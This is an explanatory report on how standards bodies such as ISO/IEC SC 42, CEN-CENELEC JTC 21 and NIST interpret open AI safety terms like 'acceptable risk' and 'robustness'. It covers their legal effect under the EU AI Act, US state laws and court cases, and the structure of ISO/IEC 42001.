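# Technical standards bodies as interpreters of AI safety terms

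## What technical standards are and who makes them

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets requirements or guidance for a product, a process or an organisation. Engineers have used standards for more than a century to make screws fit and lifts stop safely. Laws and company commitments on AI safety use words such as "appropriate", "acceptable" and "robust", mostly without stating what would satisfy them, and legislators have looked to standards bodies to supply the criteria. Three bodies matter most here: SC 42, an international committee under the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC); JTC 21, a European committee; and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency.

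### Obligations that leave the measure open

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to the risk it poses, applies its main product-safety duties to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to reduce risk until what remains "is judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*). The clause does not specify who judges this or how much risk is acceptable, so two assessors can reach opposite conclusions without misreading the law. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants under fifty and 3% of those over fifty. One assessor might find the remaining risk acceptable because human recruiters do worse with both groups. Another might conclude that the provider should have closed the age gap before selling the tool, because the same article requires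 risks to be reduced "in as far as technically feasible".

Article 15 has a similar gap. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Almost any system could be more resilient if its maker spent more money or gave up some performance, so "possible" means little until someone decides how much of each to require. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, warns that the Act does not clearly define these terms. The legislators seem to have known this, since the same article tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex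 III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Companies write this way too. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its published policy on severe risks, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

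That vagueness became a legal question in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes the release as the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had skipped the safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) that its safety framework attaches to that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a breach could bring fines of millions of dollars, because a California law, SB 53, has required large developers since January 2026 to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI answered that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards to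 apply only to a model that also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

Much of the dispute comes from the framework's layout. In the table row for High cybersecurity capability, the phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the column that describes the risk. The next column lists the required safeguards, including those against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, without that condition. OpenAI applies the condition to the safeguards too, but its critics do not. Agreeing on the wording would not have settled the dispute, because OpenAI also conceded, according to Nolan, that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests.

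In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for the safety of their most capable systems, but acknowledges that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". The company would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. In the shorter run, it suggests that independent bodies, including standards-setting organisations, might review the arguments.

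### What counts as a standard

Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in IEC's online vocabulary, reproduces the definition that ISO and IEC share. A standard is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Consensus here means that no important party keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue, so the vote need not be unanimous. A text that consists only of guidelines can qualify, so a court or a customer learns rather little from the fact that a standard exists for some aspect of AI safety.

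The verbs in a standard show how binding each sentence is. "Shall" states a requirement, and an organisation that ignores it cannot claim to follow the standard. "Should" marks a recommendation, which under the drafting rules in ISO/IEC (2004) means that one option is "particularly suitable" but others remain open. "May" gives permission. Editors guard these distinctions closely, and a later revision of the ISO/IEC rules removed "needs to" from the permitted substitutes for "shall". If a clause reads "the provider shall record its criteria for acceptable risk", the provider chooses the criteria, but an auditor can fail a provider that has no record of them. If "shall" were changed to "should", the provider would still choose the criteria and could pass without recording them.

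"Shall" also appears throughout the AI Act. It binds everyone within a statute's scope, but a standard's "shall" binds only those who choose to claim conformity or whom a contract or law requires to follow the standard. ISO tells its drafters that "ISO standards are not law" and that they may not include a requirement to comply with the law.

A standard also has normative parts, which contain what a user needs in order to conform, and informative parts, which only help the user understand. An annex can be either. Standards Norway's *Opplæringstrinn II* (2024), a training course for standards writers, teaches that a normative annex is an integral part of the requirements and an informative one is guidance. A worked example of a risk threshold in an informative annex therefore doesn't oblige anyone to use that threshold. The course also teaches that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC draft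 by the same ISO/IEC rules. European standards written to support a law carry an annex that maps the law's requirements to the standard's clauses, so readers can check which legal duties the standard addresses.

Standards bodies also publish documents that are not full standards. According to ISO (2021), the drafting rules also cover technical specifications and publicly available specifications, and apply as far as practicable to technical reports and guides. A technical specification can contain requirements, but the committee publishes it when the subject is still developing or when there is not yet agreement on a full standard. A technical report contains only information, such as survey results or an account of current practice, so nobody can conform to it, and a company that advertises compliance with one is either mistaken or misleading its customers. For example, ILNAS, Luxembourg's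 standards body, lists both a report and a draft standard from JTC 21's work on conformity assessment, the process of checking whether a system meets its requirements. CEN/CLC/TR 17894:2024 is the technical report, and prEN 18285 is a draft European standard for an assessment framework. "TR" marks a technical report, "EN" a European standard, and "pr" a draft.

### The three bodies

In 2017, ISO and IEC set up a joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, which send experts and vote. Companies and universities take part through these national delegations. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat, according to ISO. Many outside organisations have liaison status, which lets them contribute to the work but not vote, including the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International and the European Trade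 Union Confederation. The committee's programme covers foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, and use cases and applications (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The committee also advises other ISO and IEC committees in fields where products now contain AI, from medical equipment to railways. Its standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them.

JTC 21 belongs to CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. *CEN and CENELEC launched a new Joint TC on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) announced the committee in March 2021, with the Danish standards body as secretariat, and the European Commission dates its establishment to June of that year. Its members, too, are national standards bodies, and the same people often contribute to both committees through them. For example, ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) offers participants in Luxembourg's national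 AI committee access to the work of both JTC 21 and SC 42. JTC 21 can adopt an SC 42 standard as a European one. It differs from SC 42 in its remit, which is "to underpin primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values", according to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* page, which lists 24 published standards.

JTC 21's documents are also voluntary, so a provider may show in some other way that it meets the AI Act. But if the Commission cites one of these standards in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers until they show otherwise. Most companies will find that benefit hard to turn down. EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the standards to be cited, and the citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's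 *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. It has no national delegations and no power to regulate AI companies, and its own staff write its guidance. Outsiders comment on drafts, and NIST decides what to change. It followed this process for its guidelines on the misuse of dual-use foundation models, which are very capable general models that could seriously threaten security or public safety in the wrong hands. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* records that the agency released a first draft in July 2024, received comments from more than 70 experts and released a second draft in January 2025. NIST calls the contents "voluntary best practices". Under the ISO/IEC definition, such a document is arguably not a standard, because no group of members had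 to reach consensus on it, but companies, auditors and legislators use NIST's documents for much the same purposes as standards.

### Why legislators delegate the detail

The AI Act's division of labour between legislation and technical standards dates from the 1980s. Before then, the European Community tried to write technical specifications into its directives, product by product, which was very slow. Under the "New Approach" of 1985, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, legislation would contain only "essential requirements", and European standards would supply the technical details.

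Parliament and Council state in the AI Act that a high-risk system must be, for example, appropriately robust. The Commission then issues a standardisation request, which asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards and lists ten areas they must cover, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. JTC 21 drafts the standards, and Commission officials attend only to observe and advise on the law. Once a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the Act and decides whether to cite it.

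There is a good case for leaving technical details to standards committees. Few legislators could specify how to test a model for poisoned training data, and the engineers who can are mostly in companies and universities, where a committee can recruit them. Standards are also easier to revise, at least in principle, because a committee can replace a test method without reopening the statute. Amending a statute is cumbersome. To change the dates on which the high-risk duties begin, the EU needed a Commission proposal, agreement from Parliament and the Council, and a new law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

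The oldest argument for technical standards is that they ease trade. If every country wrote its own robustness test, a developer would have to pass each one. HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from the Croatian standards body, lists the prevention of trade barriers among the main benefits of standardisation. Agreements between the European and international bodies let CEN adopt an ISO text in full. Small firms may gain most, since they have the fewest resources to work out for themselves what "appropriate" requires. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, makes a similar point when it links standards to a level playing field.

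The weak spot in dividing work between legislators and standards bodies is the assumption that goals can be cleanly separated from means. *European AI standardization and the AI Act* (Hilding and Fischer, 2024), a presentation by two consultants at Danish Standards, assigns political decisions to the legislator. That works well for a lift, where the law requires that the cabin must not fall and engineers calculate how strong the cable must be. What counts as an "acceptable" risk to a job applicant's rights is much harder to settle by calculation. Whoever defines "acceptable" makes part of the political decision, and the European Commission itself describes standardisation as a private activity, "market driven and consensus-based".

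### Six tests for a source of meaning

The ISO/IEC guide (2019) lists standards bodies' own principles for good work: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, and coherence. These principles concern how a committee should behave. A developer, auditor or judge deciding whether someone met an obligation needs to judge the standard itself by somewhat different criteria.

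A standard needs authority first, because even a precise text settles nothing if courts and regulators have no reason to heed it. That authority may come from a citation in the Official Journal, a reference in a statute, or wide use in an industry. The standard also needs precision, which means that two competent assessors with the same evidence would usually reach the same verdict. An instruction to "define criteria for acceptable risk" is imprecise on the central question of how much risk is acceptable, because it leaves that decision to the provider, although an auditor can still check that the provider made one.

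A standard is timely if it exists before the duty applies and still fits the technology when someone relies on it. Precision makes this harder to achieve, because a numerical threshold or a named attack method goes out of date much faster than a general instruction. Fair authorship also makes it harder, because giving the people who bear the risk a real say alongside the companies that create it means more parties have to agree, which takes longer.

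The test for public access is whether anyone the standard binds or protects can read it without paying. A rejected job applicant who cannot see the standard has little chance of arguing that the recruiter's software fell short of it. The sixth test is whether some person or institution can challenge a faulty standard and get it changed or withdrawn, preferably before too many systems have passed an audit against it.

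## How a technical standard gains legal effect

A standards committee cannot make its own document binding. The document gains legal force when someone with legal power, such as a regulator, a legislature or a party to a contract, attaches a consequence to following or ignoring it. For AI, the strongest consequence is the EU's presumption of conformity. Some American states have made following standards part of a legal defence, and California requires large developers to explain how they use them. Everywhere else, standards have legal effect indirectly, through contracts, certificates and courts' views of what a careful company would have done.

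### From request to citation

The European route starts with a standardisation request. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter to the Commission's president, dates the first request on AI to 22 May 2023. That was more than a year before the AI Act became law, so CEN and CENELEC began work from a proposal that Parliament and the Council were still changing. The Commission replaced the first request in June 2025. The new one, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), keeps the same ten subject areas but ties them to the final law's provisions on high-risk systems (Articles 9 to 15), providers' quality management (Article 17) and conformity assessment (Article 43). The new request expires on 28 February 2027.

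The request interprets some of the Act's open terms. "State of the art" means "a developed stage of technical capability at a given time", based on consolidated findings and accepted as good practice, and it need not include research that is still experimental. This is a fairly conservative reading, under which the maker of a recruitment tool would not have to adopt a bias-correction method that appeared in a preprint last month. "Accuracy" means the system's capability to perform the task its developers designed it to do. The request includes a warning to the committee not to confuse this with the narrower statistical measure.

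The request gives much less guidance on risk. In it, the Commission repeats the Act's definition, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, and tells the standards bodies to ensure that high-risk systems "do not pose unacceptable risks" to public interests. Neither the legislators nor the Commission defined "unacceptable", so they left its meaning to the committee, although the Commission also asks for "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable.

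The Commission told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials had registered to follow JTC 21's drafting, and that in February 2025 about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft then in progress. The Commission hires outside consultants to judge whether draft standards for some other laws are fit for citation, but it chose to assess the AI Act standards itself, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting*. After the national bodies have commented and voted, the Commission can refuse to cite the finished standard, but it says it is not allowed to interfere with the technical content.

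Only citation in the Official Journal gives a standard legal effect. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the quality management standard, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Although the standard was complete, its users had no presumption of conformity until the citation took effect three months later, in October.

### What the presumption covers

Article 40 of the AI Act creates the presumption of conformity, which the European Commission describes as a shift in the burden of proof onto public authorities. The recruitment tool, for example, wrongly rejects more applicants over fifty than under fifty. A cited standard on accuracy might require its provider to measure errors by age group and keep the gap below a stated limit. If the provider did so, a regulator who objected would have to show that the tool's accuracy was not "appropriate".

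A provider that follows a cited standard can prove compliance with the Act more easily, but the presumption of conformity is rebuttable. An authority can show that the provider did not really follow the standard, or that the system falls short of the Act even though the provider did. The European Commission therefore overstated the effect when it told the Ombudsman that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". Even when a system complies with the Act, Article 82 lets a national authority demand corrective measures if the system still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

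The presumption also applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. The 2025 request requires Annex Z, which maps a standard's clauses to the law, to list any relevant requirements that the standard omits or covers only in part. A clause that only refers to another standard does not count as covering what that other standard covers. If the standard defines a term differently from the Act, the Act's definition prevails. An auditor assessing a claim of conformity should probably read Annex Z first.

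The first standard the Commission cited is on quality management, which Article 40 does not appear to cover. The article attaches the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which ends at Article 15, and the 2025 request also describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. Quality management is in Article 17, in the next section. An amendment of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the Commission to request further standards that facilitate "joint compliance and presumption of conformity" with both sections. The legislators evidently assumed that the presumption could reach Article 17. That reading is sensible, since a citation with no effect would be pointless, but it rests on inference from a later amendment, and a defendant would be safer with a clear sentence in Article 40.

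A provider that proves compliance without the standards must make the whole case itself, and it may lose access to a cheaper method of assessment. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI system can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications (technical texts that the Commission adopts itself), covering all the requirements in Section 2. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, face a similar condition. Applying EN 18286 does not satisfy these conditions, because it covers the provider's organisation rather than the AI system. Until standards for the systems themselves arrive, these companies will generally have to pay for an outside assessment.

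### James Elliott Construction

A dispute about cracked floors in Dublin settled the legal status of harmonised standards in EU law. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre with crushed stone from a supplier called Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, which swells when exposed to moisture and air, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The builder paid for the repairs and sued Irish Asphalt. Their contract required stone that met an Irish standard implementing EN 13242, a European harmonised standard. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether that court had the power to interpret a standard written by a private body.

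In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it had jurisdiction to interpret a harmonised standard, because such a standard forms part of EU law once its reference appears in the Official Journal. A private organisation drafts the text, but the Commission starts the process, monitors it and publishes the reference, and the essential requirements of the underlying directive limit what the text may contain. The Court therefore treated the standard as a measure that implements the directive.

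Under the judgment, a national judge who is unsure what a clause of a cited AI standard means can ask the Court of Justice, whose answer will then hold across the EU. A committee's understanding of its own wording is therefore not final. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, relied on the judgment in its complaint to the Ombudsman, arguing that if these texts are part of EU law, the people affected should be able to see who writes them. The Court built on the judgment in 2024 when it ruled on public access to standards.

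The Commission accepts that the ruling makes it responsible for "detailed monitoring" and for checking final drafts. It says it has since tightened its procedures, and it moved citations from the Official Journal's information series to its legislation series. It still maintains that the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content. These positions are in tension, because the Court gave standards legal status on the basis of public control over them, while the Commission disclaims control over technical choices that may decide whether software assesses an applicant fairly.

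The Court also held that the presumption attached to the standard existed to help goods move freely between countries. It did not bind the Irish courts when they decided, under general sale-of-goods law, whether the stone was of merchantable quality and fit for its purpose. The standard also did not determine how or when a court had to establish that the stone met the contract. If the same reasoning applies to the AI Act, which seems likely, a developer could rely on a valid presumption against the regulator and still lose a lawsuit brought by a customer who bought a recruitment tool that didn't work.

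### General-purpose models have no standard yet

Article 40 also covers general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks, including the largest language models. Providers that follow a cited standard could be presumed to meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 deals mainly with documentation and copyright. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those with large effects across the EU. But the 2025 request covers only standards on high-risk systems, so nobody is writing a standard that could create this presumption for general-purpose models.

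The Commission has chosen to wait before starting work on standards for general-purpose AI models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that it wanted to test the existing code of practice first, and that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030. The amendment of July 2026 added a duty to request more standards "without undue delay", but only for the high-risk chapter and its overlap with other product laws. The Commission appears not to have requested standards for general-purpose models by the end of 2026.

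Until a harmonised standard is published, Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let a provider rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The code is voluntary, and independent experts drafted it under the Commission's AI Office, with comments from companies and civil society. According to interface, a think tank, the experts needed eleven months, whereas standards bodies can take years. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta became subject to this requirement when it declined to sign the code in July 2025.

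Following the code does not create a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission calls "unique to harmonised standards". This may make little practical difference at first, because the Commission both endorsed the code and enforces these duties, and fining a company for following it would look odd. It would matter more in court, where a judge reviewing a fine or hearing an injured person's claim would have no statutory reason to presume that a signatory had complied.

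The July 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power under the original Article 56(6) to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by a formal legal act. The Commission must assess whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish its findings. In its assessment, it must take "utmost account" of the opinion of a board of member states. For the most powerful models, the EU therefore has the weakest form of its system, an approved text that carries no presumption of conformity.

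### Defences in American state law

A safe harbour is a statutory rule that protects a company from liability if it follows a named standard or framework. Ohio passed one for data breaches in 2018. It gives a business sued over a data breach a defence if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. Colorado and Texas borrowed the idea for AI, but in a much narrower form.

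Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It offered a defence to companies that met two conditions. First, the company had to discover and cure the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or an internal review. Second, it had to be following the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, a substantially equivalent framework, or one that the attorney general had designated. The company had to prove that it met both conditions, which is the reverse of the European arrangement. The Act also required companies that used high-risk systems to have a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of the same documents.

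The Act limited the defence to actions brought by the attorney general, so a company could not have used it against a rejected applicant who sued under ordinary discrimination law. Colorado appears to have abandoned the scheme before any company could use it. Legislators postponed the Act from February to 30 June 2026, and in May 2026 they passed a narrower law on automated decisions to replace it from January 2027. The new law seems to contain no defence based on NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

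The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which has applied since 1 January 2026, names a different NIST document, the Generative AI Profile. This profile adapts the general framework to systems that produce text, images and similar content. A court cannot find a defendant liable if the defendant discovers its violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with the most recent version of the profile or with another recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 could presumably also qualify, although the Texas text does not name it. A company that discovers its violation through outside feedback or adversarial testing has the defence without following any framework. The clause does not protect a company that follows the NIST profile faithfully but never discovers its violation.

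The Texas defence is also of limited value because most of the Act's prohibitions on private companies require intent, such as intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm. A company that merely built a system carelessly has usually not broken the Act. The attorney general must also give the company notice and sixty days to fix the problem before suing.

Neither state explained how to tell whether a company complies with a NIST framework. NIST's framework has no pass mark or official certificate, so "substantially complies" is another open phrase that a court would have to interpret. A lawyer could reasonably advise a client to record how it addressed every part of the framework, but that record might not be enough.

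Both statutes refer to the newest version of the NIST text. If NIST rewrites the Generative AI Profile, the Texas defence changes without a vote by the state legislature. The European Commission instead cites a particular edition and has to assess a revised one before it gains the same effect. The American method keeps the law up to date without further work by legislators, but it also lets NIST change the terms of a state-law defence, perhaps without considering that use.

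### California's duty to explain

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, an amount that only the largest training runs reach. These companies must publish a safety framework that describes how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The clause names no document and sets no minimum. A developer could comply with it by writing that it had studied ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's guidance, adopted some of the testing advice and rejected the rest as unsuitable for its models.

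The law is more naturally read as requiring disclosure than as requiring companies to adopt standards. The statute requires a company to describe how it "approaches" incorporating standards. This wording gives a little support to the argument that a company cannot describe how it incorporates standards unless it incorporates some. But a court that read a duty to adopt standards into the word would have to decide which ones, with no help from the text. Disclosure lets outsiders compare developers, and a company that ignores a widely used standard has to say so publicly or give an awkwardly vague description.

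The disclosure can still become an obligation, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI relies on this rule. If a company writes that it "tests all models according to NIST's guidelines on misuse", skipping a test in those guidelines could breach state law, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, even though NIST calls the guidelines voluntary. If the company writes that NIST's guidelines "inform" its testing, it commits itself to almost nothing. A cautious legal department will prefer the second wording, so the law may produce long lists of standards that companies have "considered" but few that anyone could enforce. The rule against materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework limits this a little, since a company cannot claim to follow a standard it has dropped.

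SB 53 can give federal documents a stronger legal effect on one narrow subject, the reporting of serious safety incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on such reporting if it is at least as strict as the state's own rules. A developer that declares its intention to follow the designated document then meets the state's reporting requirements by complying with it. A voluntary federal text could therefore replace a statutory duty if the state designates it.

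### Contracts, certificates and reasonable care

A customer can make a voluntary standard binding on a supplier, without any statute, by writing it into a contract. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool might require the supplier to hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 for as long as the contract runs. The supplier then owes the hospital compliance with every requirement in the standard, and the hospital can withhold payment or claim damages if the supplier lets its processes lapse. In the case of the Dublin youth centre, the contract of sale likewise required the stone to meet a standard. But normally only the parties to a contract can enforce its terms, which excludes the hospital's patients, and the hospital may prefer a discount to a lawsuit.

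A government department can impose one standard on hundreds of suppliers through its purchasing. EU procurement law limits this somewhat, because a public buyer that refers to a standard in its technical specifications must generally accept an equivalent. A bidder can therefore offer other proof that its system achieves the standard's purpose. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a country that regulates a product must use relevant international standards as a basis for its rules unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate. The agreement binds governments, not developers, but it gives a committee such as SC 42 influence over future laws.

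A standard can become almost compulsory when buyers refuse to deal with anyone who lacks a certificate. The Court of Justice considered such a case in *Fra.bo* (C-171/11, 2012). A private German association had changed its testing requirements and then withdrawn its certificate for an Italian firm's copper pipe fittings. German law did not require the certificate, but it presumed that certified fittings were compliant, and customers bought almost no others. The Court held that the association had to respect the EU's rules on free movement of goods because it effectively controlled access to the market. An AI developer shut out by a certifier might use the same argument, but it would need to show that the certifier had similar control. No AI certificate is clearly that important to market access yet.

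In negligence cases, courts also use published standards as evidence of reasonable care. An injured person can argue that the defendant ignored precautions its whole industry knew about, and the defendant can answer that it followed the recognised practice. Neither argument is conclusive. In the classic American authority, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios to receive weather warnings lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

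Following a standard may not protect an AI developer in court. A list of security tests published in 2026 reflects what the committee's members could agree on by then, and a court in 2029 might find that a careful developer would have gone well beyond it. There is also the opposite risk that a judge with no technical background will treat the standard as the best available description of good practice, even if the committee deliberately left the hard questions to the provider.

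Europe's new Product Liability Directive gives standards a further indirect role from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets a court presume a product defective if the injured person shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A developer that followed a cited standard is better placed to deny such a breach. But following the standard is not a general defence, and the claimant can still try to prove that the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

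## ISO and IEC: shared vocabulary and certifiable management systems

SC 42 gives meaning to safety terms through two standards. ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary standard, defines the terms, and SC 42's other documents reuse its entries. ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard, sets requirements for how organisations manage AI. Auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001 but not against a vocabulary, which contains only definitions and explanations.

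### Three words an auditor might have to test

ISO/IEC (2022) describes ISO/IEC 22989, a glossary, as an aid to writing other standards and to communication between people with different interests in AI. JTC 21 adopted it unchanged in June 2023, and the national standards bodies of 34 countries then had until December to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. The British edition, BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023* (2023), includes a warning that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

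ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". The wording appears in the committee's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, a working page from about 2022 that compares the definitions in its documents. No system meets this definition if it is read literally. The recruitment tool would lose accuracy if it received CVs in a language missing from its training data, and it would stop working if its server lost power. An auditor can test robustness only after somebody has decided which circumstances count and how large a drop in performance to tolerate.

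*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", and shows how far the answers can differ between similar systems by comparing two image classifiers that detect disease. Researchers tested one, which finds kidney cancer in tissue slides, against six kinds of attack that slightly alter an image to mislead the model. The other, which looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, was trained on images from a Chinese hospital and tested on American ones. Both were reasonable tests of robustness, but a good result on one would reveal little about performance on the other.

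SC 42 is drafting a test method, ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025), that fills some of these gaps. The draft repeats the phrase "under any circumstances" and then narrows it. An organisation must document the conditions its neural network is intended for, specify the disturbances it should withstand and, before the test, set a threshold for the drop in performance. The network counts as robust if the drop is smaller than the threshold. For example, the developer of a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany might test it with background noise and also on Austrian speakers, who fall outside its intended use.

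An auditor could check each of those steps, but the organisation chooses the threshold and has to justify it by reference to the task, the context and existing good practice. Two developers whose identical models lose five percentage points of accuracy in a noisy room could get opposite results because one allowed a drop of three points and the other allowed ten.

ISO/IEC 22989 defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". SC 42 borrowed the phrase from an information security standard, and Electropedia's *reliability* (2020) uses the same words for internet-connected devices. An auditor can easily test consistency by submitting one CV to a hiring tool a hundred times and comparing the scores. Checking whether the behaviour is intended is harder, because the developer may never have written down what it intended. If nobody specified how the tool should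 treat a gap in employment, an auditor cannot tell whether marking applicants down for one is a fault. Software engineers often use a fuller definition, in which a reliable system performs specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period, which gives an auditor more to check.

Controllability is the most testable of the three terms. It means that a human or another external agent can intervene in the system's functioning. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) gives two conditions for it: the system can show its state to its controller, and it can accept and carry out instructions that change that state. A tester can send a stop command and measure how long the system takes to stop. Passing this test doesn't show that a person is monitoring the system, because the controller may be another piece of software and the specification treats controllability as only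 a technical prerequisite of human oversight.

The committee's documents sometimes use the same word in different senses. ISO/IEC 22989 defines an autonomous system as one that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention. A 2020 report on software testing, which SC 42 includes in its comparison, defines autonomy as the ability to work for sustained periods without human intervention. A coding model that works all night on an assigned task is autonomous under the testing report but not under ISO/IEC 22989, because it has kept the goal it was given. A lawyer could therefore cite these documents for either reading of OpenAI's term "long-range autonomy".

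ISO/IEC 22989 does not include "safety" among its trustworthiness terms, although two earlier reports define it in different ways. The vocabulary also predates ChatGPT. ISO/IEC closed the vote on a draft amendment about generative AI in November 2025, and the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC (2025) gives March 2027 as the planned date of the European version.

### ISO/IEC 42001 step by step

The second way to fix the meaning of words is to regulate the organisation that uses them. ISO defines an AI management system as the connected parts of an organisation that set policies and objectives for responsible AI, and the processes for achieving them (quoted by Hyperproof, a compliance software company). ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, contains the requirements for such a system. It is meant for organisations of any size that provide or use AI, to help each one do so responsibly "in pursuing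 its objectives" (ISO/IEC, 2023). The organisation decides those objectives itself, along with much else that the standard covers.

The organisation first works out its role, for instance as a developer or a user of AI, and sets the scope of the management system, which might be the whole company or the activities around a single product. Top management then adopts an AI policy, which must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the system. According to ISMS.online, another compliance company, the policy and objectives must also be compatible with the organisation's strategic direction, so a company that plans to release models quickly can write a policy that suits quick releases.

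The organisation then sets objectives, which should be measurable where practicable. Possible objectives in Annex C include robustness, safety and security, as the contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) shows. The annex is informative, so an organisation may choose others.

For the risk assessment, the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, then identifies its risks and compares them with those criteria. It must also carry out an impact assessment, which considers the consequences for individuals, groups and society. For example, a risk assessment might list the recruitment tool's age gap as a possible legal cost to the provider, while the impact assessment must describe what happens to the applicants. The organisation must take the impact assessment into account when it assesses risk, but the standard sets no level of harm at which the organisation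 must abandon a product.

The organisation then picks controls, the measures it will use to deal with its risks. According to RiskProfs, a training company, Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives, on subjects that include data, impact assessment, the system's life cycle and relations with suppliers. The organisation compares its own measures with this list to check that it has not overlooked anything. It then records which controls it has adopted and which it has left out, with reasons, in a statement of applicability. Annex A is normative, but an organisation can conform to the standard without using every control in it. A customer will probably learn more about what a particular supplier's certificate means from the statement of applicability than from the standard.

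The organisation then has to run the system, audit it internally at planned intervals, report the findings to management and correct what went wrong. Certification is optional. An outside body examines the documents, then interviews staff and inspects records to see whether practice matches them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between.
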